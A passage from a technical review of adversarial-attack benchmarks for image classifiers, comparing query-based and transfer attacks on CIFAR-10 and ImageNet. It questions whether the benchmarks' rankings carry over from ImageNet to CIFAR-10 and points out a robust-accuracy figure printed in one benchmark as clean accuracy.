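For CIFAR-10, Zheng and colleagues use all 10,000 test images, with an l-infinity budget of 0.03 (about 7.7/255) or an l2 budget of 1. They run the query attacks against a ResNet-50, a VGG-19, an Inception-v3, a DenseNet-121 and two adversarially trained wide ResNets. For the transfer attacks, they generate adversarial images on four ordinary networks and test them on nine, one of which is adversarially trained. The benchmark reports the success rate and the mean and median number of queries. These averages leave out failed attacks, so they have the bias described earlier.

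Zheng and colleagues name four winners:

- CISA among label-only attacks;
- MCG among score-based attacks;
- SIA among non-targeted transfer attacks;
- the Bayesian surrogate, which they call Bayesian Attack, among targeted transfer attacks.

CISA and MCG both use surrogate models, so their wins don't show that they search better than attacks that rely only on the target model's outputs. Among attacks without a surrogate, RayS was the best random search when the attacker sees only labels, and Square Attack was the best when the attacker sees scores. SignHunter was the best method that estimates gradients. MCG's advantage over Square Attack also depends on the perturbation budget. On an ImageNet ResNet-50 with a budget of 1/255, both succeeded on 31% of images.

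The transfer averages include some white-box results. Zheng and colleagues average over 17 ImageNet models, including the ResNet-50 they use to make the images. For ensemble attacks, five of the 17 are surrogates. Their best combination, SIA with an ensemble, averaged 78.5%. If it fooled its five surrogates every time, its average on the other 12 models was about 69.5%. An attack with one surrogate gets only one white-box result, so the averages favour ensembles. A fair comparison would use the same 12 models for both.

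The benchmark also tests the common assumption that images transfer when the surrogate has a similar architecture. Zheng and colleagues tried all 144 pairings of 12 ImageNet networks from four families. Images transferred fairly well within every family, but they also transferred well between ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and Swin, a transformer. The similarity between the perturbations that fool each model predicted transfer better than architecture did. Zheng and colleagues measured this similarity by modeling both sets of perturbations as probability distributions and calculating the divergence between them. An attacker would need to query the attacked model to estimate this divergence, so it is more useful for explaining transfer than for picking a surrogate in advance.

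### Does the ranking hold on CIFAR-10?

The four winners come from ImageNet results with a ResNet-50. Zheng and colleagues publish the CIFAR-10 results on an online leaderboard rather than in the paper, and the paper gives no evidence that the ranking is the same on CIFAR-10. To test whether results generalise across datasets, they used five random samples of ImageNet. The rankings were stable across those samples, but that is weak evidence about a dataset with smaller images and fewer classes.

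One reason to expect different results on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet is that the methods being compared change. DRA, which retrains the surrogate, beat the Bayesian surrogate on ImageNet for non-targeted attacks under an l-infinity limit. Zheng and colleagues list no settings for DRA on CIFAR-10 because its developers released no code for that dataset.

Zheng and colleagues also use nearly the same settings for score-based attacks on both datasets. Square Attack's first squares cover 5% of the image, so they are 7 pixels wide on CIFAR-10, compared with 18 pixels in the attack's usual CIFAR-10 setting. Smaller squares could slow the attack at the start, when it normally makes its largest gains, so a poor CIFAR-10 score for Square Attack might reflect the settings rather than the method.

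Momentum attacks may have a similar disadvantage. On ImageNet, Zheng and colleagues found that these attacks did best with 10 steps and got worse with more, unless the step size shrank during the attack. They set NI-FGSM, one of these attacks, to 10 steps for non-targeted attacks on ImageNet but 100 on CIFAR-10.

The Bayesian surrogate has the strongest evidence from outside the benchmark, having led the CIFAR-10 comparison by Li, Guo and colleagues. However, they developed the method, and their comparison used non-targeted attacks, whereas its benchmark win is for targeted ones. The other three wins should count as ImageNet results until someone confirms them on CIFAR-10.

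### Robust accuracy printed as clean accuracy

Rerunning attacks doesn't prevent every copying error. Zheng and colleagues give the clean accuracies of their two adversarially trained query models as 60.75% and 62.80%. RobustBench lists these same figures as accuracies under AutoAttack for models with the same architecture from the same two papers, and lists their clean accuracies as 87.33% and 89.48%.

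The mistake greatly exaggerates how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy. In the benchmark's table, these models have clean accuracy more than 30 percentage points below that of the ordinary networks, but the real difference is about five to seven points. The mistake would also distort any success rate that a reader calculated from the table. An attack that left the first model with 60.75% accuracy would seem to have achieved nothing, when it had succeeded on about 30% of the images that the model first classified correctly. The table lists the correct clean accuracy, 89.69%, for the third adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, which is used for transfer attacks.

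### Curves for four kinds of attacker

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong et al., 2020) compares defences rather than attacks. It covers eight CIFAR-10 "defence models", one of which is an ordinary ResNet-56 included for comparison, and tests them against white-box, transfer, score-based and label-only attackers.

They report curves instead of single scores. A curve of accuracy against the perturbation budget shows the clean accuracy at a budget of zero, so a mix-up like the one above would be easy to notice.

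In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, the basic iterated attack takes 20 steps in white-box tests but 10 in transfer tests, and each step moves a pixel value by 0.15 times the budget. Twenty steps are enough to move a value to one edge of the budget and then all the way to the other, while ten can move it to one edge and only halfway back to where it started. Part of the gap between the white-box and transfer curves could therefore come from the number of steps, although extra steps often help less in a transfer attack.

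The ranking of the defences changed with the budget and the measure, as in the TRADES and JPEG comparisons described earlier, and with the type of attacker. Defences that use randomness held up particularly well against query attacks. The benefits of adversarial training carried over best from one type of attacker to another. A developer who expects only query attacks could therefore reasonably choose a different defence from one who fears that the weights will leak.

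### Giving every attack the same access

Suya and colleagues reviewed 164 attacks from 2014 to 2023. They sorted them by query access, how detailed the model's answers are, and the quality and quantity of the attacker's data, rather than by how the attacks work. Most of the attacks fall into a few combinations of these four properties.

Attack research has neglected models that return scores for only their top $k$ classes. Suya and colleagues adapted attacks designed for full scores to this case and beat all earlier methods for it, but their result was still worse than that of the best label-only attacks. The methods for this case must be less developed, because an attacker who receives top-$k$ scores can always ignore them and run a label-only attack.

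Bhambri and colleagues describe a targeted attack on ImageNet by Ilyas and colleagues. The attack starts from an image of the target class and moves it towards the original image in steps small enough to keep the target among the top $k$ classes.

Suya and colleagues also found papers that compared a new attack with older attacks that had less access. When they gave surrogates to one of the older attacks, which had used only queries, it beat the newer attack that had been presented as better.

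Surrogates can greatly reduce an attack's average query count. As a rough example, suppose an attacker first submits an image made on a surrogate, which works 84% of the time, and spends another 400 queries on each image where it fails. The average is then about 65 queries, less than half of what Square Attack needed on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 described earlier. The attack would look efficient even if its search were quite poor.

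*TransferBench*, from 2025, applies this kind of check to attacks that combine several surrogates. It covers 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including attacks on robust models and different choices of surrogates. Existing methods did poorly in the harder settings, and using queries to refine the images gave little or no benefit over transfer alone. Surrogate-assisted query attacks did well in *BlackboxBench*, but that benchmark compares them with attacks that have no surrogate, while *TransferBench* compares them with attacks that use surrogates without queries. Both results make sense if most of the benefit comes from the surrogates.

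Comparisons of transfer attacks should also account for running time. Papers usually give each attack the same number of steps, but a step that computes gradients on five surrogates takes roughly five times as long as a step on one. Suya and colleagues compare attacks by running time instead, and some attacks reach notably higher success rates when they can use the time for more steps. An attack that gets worse with extra steps, as the momentum methods did, won't benefit unless its settings also change.

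An attack's results can depend on its implementation, even when the method and the access are the same. In *AttackBench*, Cinà et al. compared more than 100 implementations of gradient attacks in over 800 configurations, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. Only a few consistently did better than the rest. They also found errors in public code that stopped some attacks from finishing. These are white-box attacks, but a transfer attacker runs the same code on a surrogate model.

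### Limits of small images and ten classes

Even a perfectly fair CIFAR-10 benchmark would leave some of these questions open. Two of the four axes that Suya and colleagues use concern the attacker's data, and these two hardly vary in CIFAR-10 experiments because nearly every attacker has the dataset's own training images.

Top-$k$ scores are also unusually informative on CIFAR-10 because it has only ten classes. The top five cover half the classes on CIFAR-10 but only 0.5% on ImageNet. If the target is the median wrong class, it starts in sixth place on CIFAR-10, just outside the top five, and around 500th on ImageNet, where the attacker may need a very different method to bring it into the top five.

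The same l-infinity budget allows a much larger total change on a larger image. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an l2 distance of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and about 12.2 on a standard ImageNet input. When Zheng and colleagues resized ImageNet pictures to between 32 and 400 pixels across, attacks succeeded less often on the smaller ones. They argue that with fewer dimensions, an attacker must make a larger change to reach a decision boundary. But shrinking a picture to 32 pixels also removes detail that the classifier relies on, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of dimensions and can't be used to predict how an attack's success on CIFAR-10 would change with larger photographs.

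Zheng and colleagues also tested a narrower range of networks on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. On ImageNet, they found that ConvNeXt and a vision transformer were harder to attack than ResNet-50 and VGG-19 for most query methods. Their CIFAR-10 models are all convolutional networks, mostly of older designs, so we can't tell from those results whether a transformer trained on small images would also be harder to attack with the same methods.
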